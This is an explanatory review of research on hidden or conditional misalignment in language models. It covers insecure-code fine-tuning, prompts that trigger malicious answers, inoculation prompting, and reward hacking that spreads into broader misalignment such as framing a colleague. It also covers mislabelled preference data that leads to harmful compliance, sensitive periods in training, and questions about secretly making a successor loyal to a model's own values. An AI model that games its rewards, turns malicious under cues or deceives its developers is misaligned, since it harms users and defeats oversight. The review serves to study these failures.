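In the recipe data, the good and bad examples were similar except for the presence of fish. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with very different data, ordinary chat conversations with helpful answers. They tested the models with and without a coding prompt, which instructed them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

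| Training mix and test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 percent insecure code, no coding prompt | below 0.4 | below 2.1 |
| 20 percent insecure code, coding prompt | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90 percent insecure code, coding prompt | 25.0 | 43.3 |

A developer who ran only the usual test would have passed a model trained on 90 percent insecure code. The coding prompt caused no misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, so the prompt's effect depends on the training whichever scale is used to measure misalignment. Other reminders of code also led the trained model to give misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

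Cutting the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent hardly changed GPT-4o's rate of misalignment under the coding prompt, and some misalignment remained at 5 percent. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of bad data and fell as the share rose further. The team checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the pattern does not seem to be due to chance.

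### Good data after bad

To test whether later good data hides the effect of earlier bad data, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models first on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the helpful conversations, instead of mixing the two.

After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, about 1 in 2,400. With the coding prompt, it gave about 10 in 2,400, or 0.41 percent. The team collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, and two of the questions produced most of the misaligned answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The team found the same pattern with a different set of good examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

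The later good data removed nearly all of the misalignment that the coding prompt could bring out and hid the small remainder. It was also much more effective than good data mixed in with the bad. The mix with 20 percent insecure code left a misalignment rate of 22.3 percent, even though it had four good examples for every bad one, compared with fewer than two in the sequence. The comparison is rough because the amounts of training differed, but it suggests that good data works better when it comes last. Lu and colleagues found the same for safety text at the end of pretraining.

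The coding prompt is only one kind of later stress, and further training is another. Huang and colleagues' repaired models relapsed after a few training steps on bad data. Dubiński and colleagues did not train their repaired models further, so the 0.41 percent may understate the vulnerability that remained.

### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy leaves the bad answers in the training data and changes the prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added to every training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They removed the instruction when they tested the model, and the behaviour mostly disappeared.

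In Tan and colleagues' introductory example, a model fine-tuned on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters learns both habits. If every training example also begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. For the insecure code, they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions.

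They attribute this to the instruction making the bad answers less surprising. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. A model told to speak Spanish already predicts Spanish, so the examples put little pressure on it to change its general behaviour. To check this, they taught a model that someone called Alice always writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against capitals, though it had not before this training.

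A less favorable explanation is that the model learns to behave one way with the instruction and another way without it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* repeated seven earlier inoculation experiments to look for this. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could make it malicious again, even though that prompt neither appeared in training nor asked for malice.

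Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. They found that innocent prompts telling these models to be truth-seeking, or direct and honest, also brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

In their strangest experiment, the team mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless-looking questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, a model asked for its name in that format said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. The team then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This nearly eliminated the Hitler answers in most of the ten models when the test left out the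 instruction, but the rate was close to 100 percent when the test included it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the Hitler answers. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a differently worded inoculation, only prompts very close to its wording still triggered them.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, offer a partial explanation for the odd triggers. They inoculated models against five kinds of bad advice. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the inoculation instruction. Across many other prompts, the strongest triggers produced internal states similar to those during training. In the smaller models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with trigger strength, compared with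 0.67 for similarity of meaning. A sentence and its negation may produce similar internal states. The evidence is correlational, though, and nobody has yet changed the internal state directly to see whether misalignment follows.

The weakness also affects one of the original controls. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes and, like Betley and colleagues, got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they presented the questions as part of preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Stating a good purpose in training therefore had the same effect as inoculation, including the side effect. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent.

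### What makes inoculation leak less

Most of this training was off-policy, meaning the model learned from answers it had not written. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on-policy, on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by instructing GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuning it on those answers with the same instruction. When the instruction was present at test time, 11.6 percent of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's wrong answers. On-policy training also removed the effect of prompts that resembled the instruction. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 as well, but not Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

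Including reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, in the training data also reduced misalignment. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time after training on answers that another model had written without reasoning. The rate was 3.1 percent when the other model had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning. Most of this improvement came from something other than the text of the reasoning, because the rate was 6.3 percent when Dubiński and colleagues deleted that text and kept only the answers and the empty reasoning markers. They suggest that the reasoning supplies a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, for example that the user wants to play a game, but this could account for only the smaller part of the improvement.

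Researchers have tried other ways to stop the leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small set of clean examples with varied prompts, which reduced the leakage, although the models still misbehaved when asked to. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to midtraining and uses an invented word that ordinary prompts would not contain. Every cue in its tests still raised misalignment, and replacing the invented word with English synonyms often did not prevent this. Conditional misalignment can therefore also arise before post-training, at least when someone tries to confine bad behaviour to a particular context.

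### Cases nobody planned

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case from much more realistic training. They trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own production runs. The models learned reward hacking, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the tasks. These models also became misaligned in other ways.

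The team then gave them standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with tools. Nobody had chosen agentic tasks as a trigger, but the researchers had given the models information about the available hacks, either in prompts or in documents added to the training data. Because none of the safety training examples involved agentic tasks, the training may have failed to affect behavior on them rather than hidden any misalignment.

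Inoculation reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in these experiments, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues think it worked better there than in their own experiments partly because the training was on-policy and included reasoning. Cheating on a coding test may also be less closely tied to malice in the pretraining data than imitating Hitler is. But the tests did not include the inoculation instruction, so they don't rule out the possibility that the instruction triggers the misalignment.

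A reproduction with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute gave less clear-cut results (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models often learned to cheat, but this did not consistently make them misaligned. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one run of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did so 65 percent of the time, and a second run with a different random seed did so 39 percent. In two of the four models, training on documents about reward hacking raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. The usual tests detected this effect of the earlier data immediately, so it was not hidden.

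Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found an accidental trigger in OLMo 2 7B, an open model that the research institute Ai2 had trained for ordinary use. They describe it in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a report from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused requests such as writing a false message about a competitor. After preference optimisation (DPO), it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The effect was stronger in the version with 32 billion weights.

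To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri looked for training examples that pushed the model in the same direction as the change in its behaviour. They collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered after it. Using the checkpoint from before DPO, they computed

b = average of [h(answer after DPO) − h(answer before DPO)]

dᵢ = h(preferred answer i) − h(rejected answer i)

where h is the average of the network's activations over an answer. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity of b and dᵢ, which is high when the two point the same way. In the pairs at the top, the prompt asked for something crude or harmful, often with detailed instructions on style. The preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

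A ranking like this could be a coincidence, so the researchers changed the data and repeated the DPO stage. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent, more than removing pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a method based on weight updates. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78 percent. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and leaving out those from the four models that contributed most to the problem reduced harmful answers by 84 percent.

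Xiao and Aranguri conclude that many of the pairs were mislabelled. The retraining is strong evidence that these pairs helped cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the labels were mistakes. Swapping the labels turns up to 30,000 pairs that train a model to comply into pairs that train it to refuse, which should make it refuse more whether or not the original labels were right. In one of the five top-ranked pairs, the label favours a poem mocking a public figure's looks over a refusal, and some developers would choose that label deliberately.

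Goodfire later applied a related method to Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. The researchers traced part of this change to individual training examples. They also found that the model had become more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that developers would be unlikely to test for.

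Tracing a behaviour to its training examples does not always work this well. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the examples that seemed most responsible for broad behaviours learned in supervised fine-tuning often changed those behaviours less than removing examples at random. A narrow change between two known checkpoints may be much easier to trace than a general tendency. In OLMo 2, the bad examples were also in the same training stage as the good ones, so the case shows how a flawed dataset can create a hidden failure, but not how such a failure survives from early training.

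### A damaged disposition or a rule about contexts

These results could mean that the bad data damages the model's general disposition, and good data covers up the damage without repairing it. They could also mean that the model learns a rule about contexts, such as "be malicious when the conversation involves code", and behaves normally elsewhere because the bad data did no damage there.

If the bad examples damaged the model's disposition, many kinds of stress should bring out the misbehaviour, including some that don't resemble those examples. The network should also look different from one that never saw them, even during ordinary conversations. If the model instead learned a rule, only prompts that resemble the bad examples should trigger the misbehaviour, and closer matches should trigger it more reliably. Good examples should remove the problem only if they share the context of the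 bad ones, because only then do they contradict the rule.

To test the effect of good examples, Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad security, legal or medical advice and added 20 percent good data. With ordinary good data, between 1.9 and 5.6 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. They then added a sentence before each question, in the user's voice, mentioning a situation from the same field as the bad advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with that sentence present.

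| Good data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half of them, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half of them, plus copies that open with an everyday situation | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half of them, plus copies that open with a situation from the bad data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Every row had the same amount of good data. The improvement came from a sentence of context at the start of a good example, as the rule reading predicts. In the recipe experiment, the equivalent would be adding some safe fish recipes.

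The third row doesn't quite fit that reading. Everyday situations rarely triggered misalignment in the security and legal models, yet good examples that opened with such situations removed most of the effect of security and legal cues. The rule may have depended on how a message begins as well as on its subject. The good examples also left the narrow habit in place. When asked directly for advice in the field of the bad data, the models still gave bad advice more than 90 percent of the time.

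The findings about similarity from Kwon and colleagues and from Li and colleagues also favour a rule. But the villain feature that Wang and colleagues found fits a damaged disposition better, because it became more active before the usual tests showed any misalignment. GPT-4.1's tendency to misbehave on ordinary questions after training on fish recipes also fits a damaged disposition better. Dubiński and colleagues think both happen. A model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour everywhere or only in the context of those examples, and the remedies work mainly on the general change.

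The rule reading explains more of the results so far, especially for mixtures, but it makes the problem sound smaller than it is. The rule limits misbehavior to certain contexts, but within them the model can misbehave in ways its training examples didn't cover. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes also gives harmful advice about money and boredom when a prompt mentions the sea.

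Almost all of these experiments used prompts that resembled the bad data, which would bring out the bad behavior on either reading. Huang and colleagues trained on bad data again, but that does not settle the matter either, since more bad data could revive a damaged disposition or extend a rule. A better test would take a repaired model and a clean one that behave alike with and without the cue, then fine-tune both on harmless data unrelated to the original bad examples. If the repaired model deteriorated more, a rule about the old context could not easily explain it.

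## Sensitive periods in animals and in neural networks

Almost all the bad examples in those experiments came late in training, so the results don't show whether the same examples would have done more harm earlier. Biologists have studied this kind of question for over sixty years, mostly in the visual system.

In a sensitive period, an experience has a stronger or more lasting effect than it would at another time. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects cannot be reversed later. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* gives a baby's attachment to a caregiver as a likely example of a sensitive period. Its example of a critical period is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother.

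A lasting effect of early experience does not by itself show that there is a sensitive period. Long exposure can also look like one, as it could among the Romanian adoptees, whose later departures also meant longer deprivation. To separate age from duration, a researcher has to keep the length of the exposure fixed and vary when it starts. For a deficit of length k that starts at time t, the sensitivity is

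S_k(t) = final error with the deficit from t to t + k − final error without it

In a sensitive period, S_k(t) is clearly higher than at other times. The period is critical if no later training or treatment can bring the difference back to zero.

### Kittens and children with cataracts

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut and later recorded from cells in its visual cortex. Normally, about 84 percent of these cells respond to either eye. After an early closure, very few responded to the deprived eye, whereas three months of closure had no effect on an adult cat. Closing both eyes did much less damage than closing one, so disuse could not fully explain the loss. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that the two eyes compete for connections to the same cells. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reviews these experiments and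 later research.

They estimated from a single animal that the period ends at about three months. Later researchers closed one eye for a fixed ten days or four weeks at different ages. The combined results suggest that vulnerability peaks at four to five weeks of age and then declines slowly until about one year.

Different abilities have different sensitive periods. In one experiment, kittens saw patterns moving in one direction through one eye, then in another direction through the other eye. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that had been open last, but preferred the direction the kitten had seen first. The sensitive period for direction had ended while the period for the balance between the eyes continued.

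Whether the damage is permanent depends on the treatment. Covering the good eye from the age of five weeks shifted the cells' responses completely towards the deprived eye, but starting at 14 weeks had no effect. Ten days of total darkness restored normal sharpness of vision in kittens even when it began eight weeks after a short closure of one eye. This treatment stops working at about six months.

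Some children are born with a dense cataract in one eye. After early surgery and extensive patching of the good eye, the treated eye can see as sharply as normal at 12 months, but it falls behind from about age two. Mitchell and Maurer call this a sleeper effect. It resembles a latent vulnerability because a test at 12 months would miss it, but it appears because other children's vision keeps improving, not because of a later stress. Such deficits may be partly reversible. After playing an action video game for 40 hours, most of seven adults who had been treated for cataracts in both eyes could see finer detail, though none reached normal vision.

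Experimenters can also change when the period occurs. Hensch (2005) attributes this control to the balance between excitation and inhibition in local brain circuits. Removing an enzyme that makes GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, delays the period, and drugs that strengthen GABA's effect make it start earlier. Later, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around inhibitory cells and limits further rewiring. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that dissolving these nets in adult rats reopened the period.

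In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) argue that neither inhibition nor anything else opens the critical period, because vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open. The usual measure, which compares the strength of the two eyes, misses these early changes because closing one eye at that age also holds back the other. They define the period only by its closing and the permanence that follows.

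Knudsen (2004) argues in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* that many circuits remain quite plastic after a sensitive period ends, but change only within limits that early experience has set. *Childhood Trauma, the HPA Axis and Psychiatric Illnesses* lists these limits among three possible reasons why a sensitive period ends. The others are that the brain matures and that learning brings itself to an end. An artificial network has no maturing cells, so a sensitive period in one would have to come from learning or from the training procedure.

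### Blurred images early in training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a sensitive period in networks that sort tiny photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. Each network trained on blurred images for some number of epochs, or passes through the training set, and then on clear images for another 160, so every network saw the same number of clear images.

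When the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate, making up to three times as many errors as one trained only on clear images. But in this design, blur that ended later also lasted longer, so Achille and colleagues then blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs at different points in training. Sensitivity peaked at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and blur much later had little or no effect. This meets the definition of a sensitive period, although the most harmful time was not the very beginning.

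Other early deficits had different effects:

| Early deficit | What the network could still learn | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | Coarse shapes | Large |
| Random noise instead of images | Nothing about real images | Smaller |
| Images upside down | All the detail, the wrong way up | Almost none |
| Category names swapped | All the detail, under the wrong names | Almost none |

Noise did less harm than blur even though it contained no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images. Similarly, raising kittens in the dark prolongs their critical period.

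To look for a cause, the team measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights, w. Let p_w(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to category y for image x. A small change δw in the weights alters these probabilities by an average amount roughly proportional to δwᵀFδw, where F is called the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the team used its trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal:

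tr(F) = E[‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²]

The gradient ∇_w log p_w(y|x) gives the rate at which the log-probability of y changes with each weight, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of those rates. E is an average over the training images, with y drawn from the network's predictions instead of the correct labels. If the trace is large, small changes to the weights have large effects on the predictions. Achille and colleagues treat the trace as a measure of the strength of the network's connections.

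The trace rose steeply early in training and then fell as accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. In networks trained only on clear images, most of this information was in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, more of it was in the higher layers, and it stayed there when the images became clear. When the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reorganise. After a long period of blur, the first layer also kept filters suited to coarse patterns. Similarly, the speech models trained first on German still showed signs of it in their lowest layers.

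The match between the two curves is suggestive but only a correlation. Many quantities change quickly early in training and slowly later, and the team fitted one curve to the other using three adjustable numbers. The team did not change the Fisher information directly to test whether sensitivity would change too.

### Why depth matters

The loss was greater in deeper networks. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a reason by studying networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. One matrix could do the same job, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new, but they do change how it learns. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, the strength σ of a pattern changes at the rate

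dσ/dt = D σ^(2 − 2/D) g

D is the number of layers and g is how strongly the data push the network towards that pattern. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so the speed depends only on the data. With three layers, it is 4/3, so a strong pattern grows faster than a weak one for the same g, and a small early advantage can become a large one.

Kleinman and colleagues first built a network with two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. They stopped one pathway from learning for 150 epochs. When they did this at the start of training, the other pathway learned every pattern and left nothing for the blocked one to learn later. In the middle of training, the same block affected only patterns that the network had not yet learned, and near the end it had almost no effect. When they blocked one pathway early and also permanently removed one pattern from the open pathway, the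 blocked pathway later learned only that pattern. Experiments on animals with a small injury to the open eye had produced the same result.

The network gave the same final outputs whether or not a pathway had been blocked, so testing its outputs would not have revealed the difference. But if the open pathway were later destroyed, a network blocked early would lose everything it had learned, while a normal network would lose only about half. This follows from the equations rather than from an experiment, but it is a simple example of a latent vulnerability.

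A second set of experiments did produce a loss of skill. Each network had to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers after seeing only 2,000 of them. This is possible if the table has a low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. Networks that trained for a long time on a table of rank 10 later did worse on one of rank 5, and the loss was greater in deeper networks. A one-layer network was unaffected, but only because it could not predict missing entries even without the earlier training.

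Starting with a simpler table did no harm, and the loss disappeared when the network was trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries. Patterns left over from the first table can still fit all the training entries from the second when there are few of them, but they no longer fit when there are more, and training eventually removes them.

### The network or the learning rate

Another possible cause of the loss in the image experiments is the falling learning rate. Achille and colleagues lowered the rate by 3 percent after every epoch, so a network that switched to clear images at epoch 100 started on them at about 5 percent of the original rate. It saw as many clear images as the other networks, but each one changed its weights much less.

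The team repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and still found a lasting loss. But the constant rate was only 0.001, while the main schedule started at 0.05 and took almost 130 epochs to fall that far. The control therefore shows that the loss can occur without a falling rate, but not that it would occur at a higher rate.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the main result, then found that resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the images became clear removed almost all of the performance loss. Pawlak calls this schedule cyclic because the rate rises again after falling. Higher rates after the reset improved recovery, while lowering the rate to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur made the performance loss worse.

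The same reset completely removed the loss from warm-starting, which means training first on a small part of the data and then on all of it. In Pawlak's experiments, starting with 1,000 clear images, or 2 percent of the training set, did more harm than starting with any of the corrupted images. So early data can cause a lasting loss because it has too little variety, even if it isn't corrupted.

Much of the apparent critical period in these image networks therefore comes from the training schedule. The period is better called "sensitive" than "critical", because one change to the schedule reverses nearly all of the damage. Like biological maturation, a falling learning rate limits later change on a timetable, regardless of what the network has learned.

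The falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, however. Early training on upside-down images did no lasting harm under the same kind of schedule, and deep linear networks lost skill even at a constant learning rate. Early data seem to determine how much later training has to undo, and the learning rate affects whether later training can undo it. Souly and colleagues' results on the order of poisoned examples showed that researchers who find a sensitive period in a language model also need to rule out the learning rate as the cause.

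Pawlak also corrupted the early images in only some categories. Overall accuracy could remain high while the network often mistook images from other categories for the affected ones. Resetting the learning rate reportedly helped less in this case, though Pawlak does not say how much less. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss this damage, but a breakdown by category would reveal it without any added stress.

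### Early data and the size of the network

Networks can also become worse at learning anything new as training continues, a problem called loss of plasticity. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that deep networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually learned new ones no better than a shallow network. Loss of plasticity differs from the lasting effect of one early experience, but it can make that effect harder to undo.

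Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied whether larger networks are better protected from harmful early data. They compared a network that trains on the target data first with one that trains on something else first. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mainly of target data. For networks with N weights, the primacy sensitivity is

Δ(N) = lim_{t→∞} [ℓ(θ_other(t)) − ℓ(θ_target(t))]

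Here ℓ is the error on the target data after t training steps, and θ_other and θ_target are the weights of the two networks. A positive value means that starting with the other data did lasting harm. Since training can't continue indefinitely, Harwani and Zheng trained until performance on the target data had levelled off.

In their simplest experiments, the other data were pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters with random labels. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000, all at a constant learning rate. A quarter of the updates in the second phase used a new set of random labels. Among narrow networks, those that had started with random labels ended up much less accurate. The gap shrank sharply as networks became wider and almost disappeared in the widest.

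By the end, networks of all sizes did poorly on the random labels from the first phase. The narrow networks had mostly lost the behaviour they learned first, but having learned it still made them learn the real task less well. Harwani and Zheng call this a latent effect, although the lower accuracy showed up on an ordinary test. Narrow networks also reused more of the units that had been most active in the first phase, which may explain why they had more trouble. As with the Fisher information, this evidence is a correlation.

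Achille and colleagues found that swapping category names did almost no lasting harm. A network can still learn what cats have in common when every cat is labelled "truck", but when the labels are random, it can only memorise the pictures one by one.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The models spent the first half of training on either English or other data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three quarters of the updates were on English and the rest on the other data. At all three sizes, the models that started with other data ended up worse at predicting English than those that started with English.

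The gap persisted in the largest language models, although it had disappeared in the widest image networks. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to training larger models on more data, so that even the largest lacked the capacity to fit it all. But their settings imply that the amount of training text fell from about 2.9 bytes per weight in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest. Souly and colleagues used far more, about 20 tokens per weight, with each token usually several bytes long. Harwani and Zheng judged that the training had largely converged, but their models may have had too little training rather than too little capacity.

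The comparison also does not separate the timing of the training data from its amount. The table shows how many updates the largest model received on each kind of data, calculated from the published settings. The last row is for a remedy that Harwani and Zheng call Exposure Therapy.

| First half of training | Updates on English | Updates on other data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75,250 | 10,750 |
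| Other data | 32,250 | 53,750 |
| Other data, with Exposure Therapy | about 48,400 | about 37,600 |

The English-first model trained on English for more than twice as many updates, so it would probably predict English better even if timing made no difference. The image experiments have a milder form of this flaw, but their second phase was much longer than the first.

Exposure Therapy gives a model some of the later data from the beginning. At each step, a batch from a fixed sample of the English data has a 30 percent chance of replacing the usual batch. This requires no extra text or updates. It improved the billion-weight models' predictions of English in every combination Harwani and Zheng tried, as well as their average performance on both kinds of data.

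These gains could be useful to a developer, but they are weak evidence for a sensitive period because the remedy also increases the number of English updates by about half. A more even mix of data could by itself explain the better average. Harwani and Zheng also tested smaller models that trained on English first and only on the new data in the second half. The remedy made little difference to how well these models learned code or mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish.

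A fairer test would keep the amount of English fixed and change only when the model trains on it, as Feng and colleagues did with their music texts.

### Lost skill and harmful dispositions

All these experiments measure a lost or weakened skill. The kittens see less, the classifiers make more mistakes, and the language models are worse at predicting English. None of them measures a harmful disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users or to help with dangerous requests. Ordinary tests of ability usually reveal a lost skill, but a model can score well on them and still have a harmful disposition.

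Harmful dispositions might also be easier to correct with later training than the effects of blur. A network that has seen only blurred images has to learn to detect fine detail, whereas a model that responds badly to a situation may already recognise it and need only a different response. That is closer to the case of a network trained with swapped category names. Experiments on image classifiers can't show whether harmful dispositions in language models are in fact easier to correct.

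## Early against late exposure in language models

Developers can test whether the timing of training data affects dispositions as well as skills by pretraining several copies of a language model, with the same kind of text at a different point in each run. Few teams have done so because each run is expensive, and the results do not consistently favour early exposure.

Moving text earlier in training usually changes other things too. If the text starts earlier and continues to the end, the model trains on more of it. The learning rate may be higher early on, so each example changes the weights more. Later training can also overwrite the effects of early text, which may give late text more influence. If late text has a larger effect, the reason may simply be that the model has had less time to forget it. An equal effect from the same amount of early text would have lasted through more forgetting.

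### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because they are pretrained on so much text about dangerous AI. A base model prompted to act as an AI has to predict what an AI would do, and its training data on that subject include films, news reports and safety research. Tice and colleagues call the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment.

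The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The natural model was trained on an ordinary web corpus. For the filtered model, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, which was about 9 percent of the documents, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. The negative-text model was trained on the natural corpus plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes the harmful choice. In the positive-text model's synthetic documents, the AI makes the right choice.

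The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. Another language model wrote the questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the essay and podcast questions but not those in the 1,503 textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't covered.

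Before post-training, the natural model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time on the essay and podcast questions and 40 percent of the time on the textbook questions. The rates were 31 and 22 percent for the filtered model, 51 and 40 percent for the negative-text model, and 9 and 6 percent for the positive-text model. Only the positive text, therefore, had an effect beyond the situations it described.

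Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the natural and negative-text models may have had little preference. The natural model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which pulls its average towards 50 percent because the team tested both orders. The positive-text model's 9 percent is much harder to explain by a lack of preference.

The effect may still be fairly narrow. The synthetic documents closely matched the questions, and stories about friendly AI characters in other settings worked much less well. The positive text also barely changed the model's answers on a standard personality test.

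All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Afterwards, the natural model chose the misaligned option 35 percent of the time, the filtered model 31 percent, the negative-text model 27 percent and the positive-text model 13 percent. The early text therefore had a lasting effect, but the effect was not hidden, because a questionnaire was enough to reveal it. Post-training may have left so much of the effect because its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions were about deception and the pursuit of power.

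### Throughout, in midtraining or at the end

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained more models, adding the synthetic text either only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens of pretraining at the end. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the essay and podcast questions. The last column shows results with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

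| Synthetic text | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural corpus) | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Positive, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Positive, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Positive, at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Negative, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
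| Negative, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Negative, at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Late text moved the base models most, in both directions, even though there was much less of it. Recency probably explains part of this. Concentration may explain some of the rest, because synthetic documents made up half the tokens in the extra final stage but only about 1 percent in the other stages.

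The learning rate is an unlikely explanation. It peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining and at 0.000225 in each of the later stages, falling to almost zero by the end of each. The late text therefore produced larger updates than the late poison did in one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where tiny updates made the poison ineffective. Even with each token weighted by the learning rate at the time, the models trained on synthetic text throughout had roughly 15 times as much exposure to it as those trained on it only late.

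After post-training, the model trained on positive text throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time, and the model given that text at the end did so 15.2 percent of the time. This gap is too small to show which timing is better. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they reflect only variation between prompt wordings. With the prompt about honesty and harmlessness, the two models were nearly equal. Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on the filtered corpus. There, positive text at the end led to fewer misaligned choices without a system prompt (11.9 against 15.6 percent) but more when the prompt said that the model was an AI assistant (14.5 against 10.6 percent).

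The effect of late positive text faded more. Between the two tests, the rate of misaligned choices rose by about 14 percentage points in the model with positive text at the end and by 4 points in the model with positive text throughout. This resembles the music experiment by Feng and colleagues, where moving texts into pretraining made a skill weaker at first but more durable. However, a model that starts with a misaligned choice rate of 0.9 percent has little room to improve.

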